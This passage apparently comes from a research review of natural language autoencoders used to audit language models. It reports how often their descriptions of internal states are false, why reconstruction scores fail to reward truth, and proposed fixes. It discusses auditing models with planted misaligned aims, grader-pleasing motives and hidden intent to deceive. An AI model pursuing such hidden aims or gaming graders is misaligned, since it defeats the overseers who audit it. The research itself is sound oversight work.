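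This comparison has two weaknesses. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, as it would in a real audit, but the model's aim had been planted using documents that described it explicitly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed an earlier study's grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, which seems reasonable but makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer never mentioned reward models.

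The method is still in use. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, it revealed cases where the model seemed to be thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned.

### How many of the claims are true

The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model is reading. For the Claude models, the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were right far more often than claims about its details. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for names and 24% for other details. A description of a passage on Korean history might correctly give the subject but name a source the passage never cites. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic advises its auditors to look for themes and check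 them by other means.

This is sensible advice, but themes are the least informative part of a description. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, defines the informativeness of a statement as −log of the share of internal states for which it is true. This is the lender's bit count applied to states instead of rules. "This is about history" carries 3 bits if it is true of 1 state in 8. A claim about a particular king carries 10 bits if it is true of 1 in 1,024, but the verbalizer is much more likely to get it wrong.

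Results for smaller models are worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. Yet a language model that read only the descriptions could pick a text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

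In one of their examples, the source text states that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives three different names, all wrong, but a reader can still tell that the text concerns somebody's real name, which may be enough to choose the right continuation. Test scores can therefore improve while the number of false claims grows. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three open models, an index of unsupported claims and writing faults rose along with the FVE in all three.

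A replication on Qwen2.5-7B tested whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. The researchers prepared one autoencoder in the usual way and another on summaries they had asked Claude to fill with false statements. Claude then judged how many of the resulting claims were true of the text, giving partial credit.

| Summaries used for preparation | FVE after preparation | FVE after training | True claims after preparation | True claims after training |
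|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reached nearly the same FVE as the first, although fewer than 1% of its claims were true, so FVE is not a useful way to tell their descriptions apart. The first autoencoder also became less truthful as its FVE improved.

Even in the false descriptions, where Claude was told to make everything up, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word is especially useful for reconstruction. Training also removes some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the phrase disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, probably because it used up limited space and was the same for every state. Reconstruction therefore favours words that vary with the model's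 state, whether or not they describe it accurately.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this problem is built into the score. A description can contain enough information to pick out a state and still be wrong about what the state does. For example, the description "the one from the dentist in Leeds who applied on Tuesday" would let a clerk find the right loan application but would not explain why the lender refused it. If the description also said "and the lender refused her because of her debts", the clerk would still find the file even if that reason were false.

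One example explanation describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the listed words to rebuild the state. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score, and replacing it with a false claim would change it only if the new wording changed the reconstruction.

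Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B could be used to check written descriptions of the model's state. For each of 40 conversations, he compared how close the reconstructions from the original description and from other descriptions came to the model's actual state. The original came closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than versions of itself with one changed claim only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, where chance is 50%. In one case, changing "trademark" to "copyright" turned a correct claim about the user's question into a false one. On average, changing one claim made the reconstruction worse by 0.06 degrees, while rewording a description without changing its meaning made it worse by 1.78 degrees.

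This supports the argument less strongly than it seems to. Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true, but Lek and colleagues found that the text failed to support 93% of the claims from Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, and no judge should be expected to do better than chance on those. The test also covers only facts about the conversation, not whether descriptions of a model's plans or motives are correct.

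The edits to the couplet and the reward look like counterexamples, because changing a descriptive word changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word simply led the reconstructor to a different state, and that the experiment on the model, not the reconstruction score, showed what that state does. They are right about the score, since the FVE would have been just as high if the edits had failed. But the edits are also the kind of independent test they ask for, and some descriptions passed it.

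The reward edit is the stronger of these results because a generic push towards a particular word would not explain it. The edit only replaced words for reward with words for penalty, and the model's answers shifted from even numbers to odd ones. In the rhyme experiment, adding a "mouse" component to a state could make the model write "mouse" even if it had never planned to write "rabbit". The experimenter could test this by adding the difference between the two lists, which depends only on the two descriptions, at a point where the model is not planning a rhyme and checking whether "mouse" still appears.

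The result shows that the state affects the choice and that the description was at least partly right about how. But the model might have treated the edit as a new instruction, so the result does not show that the original state was a belief about rewards. Šekrst and Geld suggest making such edits routine. If changing a claim does not affect the reconstruction, auditors should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, they can use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.

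They also point out that checks are hardest to find where auditors need them most. Anthropic could search its training data for the faulty translations, but it has no record of whether a model secretly intends to deceive someone. This is a serious limitation, but auditors can still test a claimed motive by what it predicts. For instance, if a description suggests that a model is trying to please a grader, they can change the grader's preferences and see whether the model's answers change to match.

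### Checking one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tries to replace the overall score with a check on each claim. The method changes one claim to a false alternative and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. The claim is *grounded* if the reconstruction worsens by more than a set threshold. In a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, about 2% of 1,517 specific claims passed (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). This is a lower bound, because in a control the method recovered only 28% of topics that the state was known to contain.

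A grounded claim can still be false. Dingeto trained autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code in which false words helped the reconstructor. For example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever a story contains a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn that "mirror" means a lamp. A separately trained reconstructor exposed the code because it depended much less on the false words.

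The released autoencoders show little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the autoencoders' descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled the points in them, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly. Private codes therefore look like a risk to monitor, while false details are already common.

Dingeto proposes changing the model under study. During its training, small additional networks learn to read chosen facts from its internal state, which makes the model more likely to keep those facts readable. Auditors can then check a description against a probe, a new network of the same kind that is trained independently. On Pythia-160M, the probe scored a true claim higher than a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a probe on a model without the extra training. The method works only for facts chosen in advance, so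 it would not help auditors find a reason for the model's behavior that nobody had thought of. Even for the chosen facts, the probe shows that the model stores them but not whether it uses them.

### Changing what the training rewards

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to using a single best guess. Suppose a state is an arrow that points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "it points left or right" rules out two of the four options, so it carries 1 bit of information. But left and right average to the centre point, as do all four directions together. The best single guess is therefore no closer on average with the description than without it, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

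In the Flow-NLA method, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the state along with the description, and must remove the noise. If the noisy arrow points somewhere between up and right, the description "it points left or right" shows that the original arrow points right, so the description earns a reward. In this example, the reward for a perfect reconstructor is about 1 bit, which matches the amount of information in the description.

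| Model | Text classified correctly, standard method | Text classified correctly, Flow-NLA | Unsupported claims, standard method | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for classifying text as the standard method's and contained fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA does not reward truth directly either. On a test of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, it did slightly worse than the standard method for two of the three models.

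Training for longer does not reliably solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing tracked their test results over 500 steps of training on Qwen3-8B. Results on all the tests improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had injected into the model's state, but got worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem. The reconstructions kept improving throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer dropped this information to make room for details that helped the reconstructor more. An auditor who chose the version with the highest FVE could therefore get a less useful one.

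One test on which results stopped improving is especially relevant to explanations of decisions. Qwen3-8B sees 30 questions with the right answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If it gets the last question wrong, a reader has to judge from the description whether the mark caused the error. The researchers know whether it did because they also ran the question without the mark. This test is about how the model would have behaved without the mark, whereas the black-square test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is about a fact about the text.

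Natural language autoencoders also failed to help with this kind of question in Karvonen and colleagues' study of natural behaviour. The study counted a claim that a prompt edit affects a behaviour as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims came from edits that an investigating model had selected as worth trying, so they were hard to dismiss as implausible. Bazzani and Mossing think the model's internal state may contain little information about what it would do under other conditions. If so, better descriptions of a single state won't solve the problem.

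Rewarding true claims directly helps, but only when the reward is used briefly. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward accurate claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly because they became vague. For a text about a Korean language programme, the ordinary verbalizer invented a student club at a particular university, while the one trained with the reward described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". The vague description is closer to the truth but rules out far fewer possibilities. When they added the reward only for a final 50 steps, the claims became substantially more accurate with a much smaller increase in vagueness, although the descriptions became less sensitive to injected concepts.
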